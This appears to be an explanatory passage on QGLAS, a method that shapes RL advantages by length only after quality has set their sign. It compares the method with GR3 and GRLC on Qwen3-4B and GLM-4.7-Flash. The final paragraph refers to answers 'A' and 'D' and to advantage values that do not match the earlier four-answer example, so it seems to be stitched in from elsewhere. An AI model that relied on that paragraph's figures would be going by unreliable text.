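Open-ended tasks such as writing have no clear threshold for a correct answer, and the scores within a group are often close together. A small adjustment for length can then turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured this by applying GR3 with α = 0.3 to stored answers. GR3 reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with graded scores, but only 0.30% when they reduced the same scores to 0 or 1.

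Their method, QGLAS, adds length only after it has computed the advantages:

1. Compute each answer's advantage from the quality score alone.
2. Take the answers with positive advantages and average their lengths.
3. Give a bonus to those that are shorter than this average. The bonus grows with the difference and reaches its maximum at half the average length.
4. Make the bonus larger when the good answers have similar quality scores, and smaller when they are far apart.

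All other advantages stay the same. Quality therefore decides whether training encourages an answer, and length affects only how strongly.

For example, suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and lengths of 1,300, 700, 300 and 1,500 tokens. Weng and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the score minus the mean of 0.6, which gives +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The two good answers average 1,000 tokens. With the paper's settings, the second answer gets a bonus of about 0.15 and moves ahead of the first. The third is much shorter than either, but it gets no bonus and training still discourages it.

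Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR3 and with GRLC, an additive method from NVIDIA, at settings that shortened answers by about the same amount. The scores are averages over three benchmarks for following instructions, answering hard requests and creative writing:

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
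| quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all the gain in quality while using about a third fewer tokens. On Qwen3-4B, it beat both other methods in all three runs. The larger model had one run per method.

Reversed signs explain part of the quality gain that GR3 lost. When the team set the advantages with reversed signs to zero during training, GR3 kept 87% of the gain instead of 76%, at about the same length. Adjusting the size of the bonus to each group also mattered, since QGLAS kept only 82% of the gain with a fixed size, even though every sign was still correct.

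These results may differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found no loss of quality in chat, partly because Weng and colleagues used an α more than 200 times as large and converted the scores differently. With α = 0.1, GR3 kept 94% of the gain and shortened answers by 17%. QGLAS still did better at similar lengths, so the choice of α does not explain the whole difference.

Because quality alone decides the direction, QGLAS also preserves any mistake in the quality score. On the instruction-following benchmark, training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.0 to 40.1, and training with QGLAS lowered it to 39.0. If QGLAS used the plain sum in the four-answer example as its quality score, D's advantage would stay positive and A's would stay negative. If it used the gated rewards instead, it would raise A's advantage from +0.17 to about +1.22, still below B's at +1.57.
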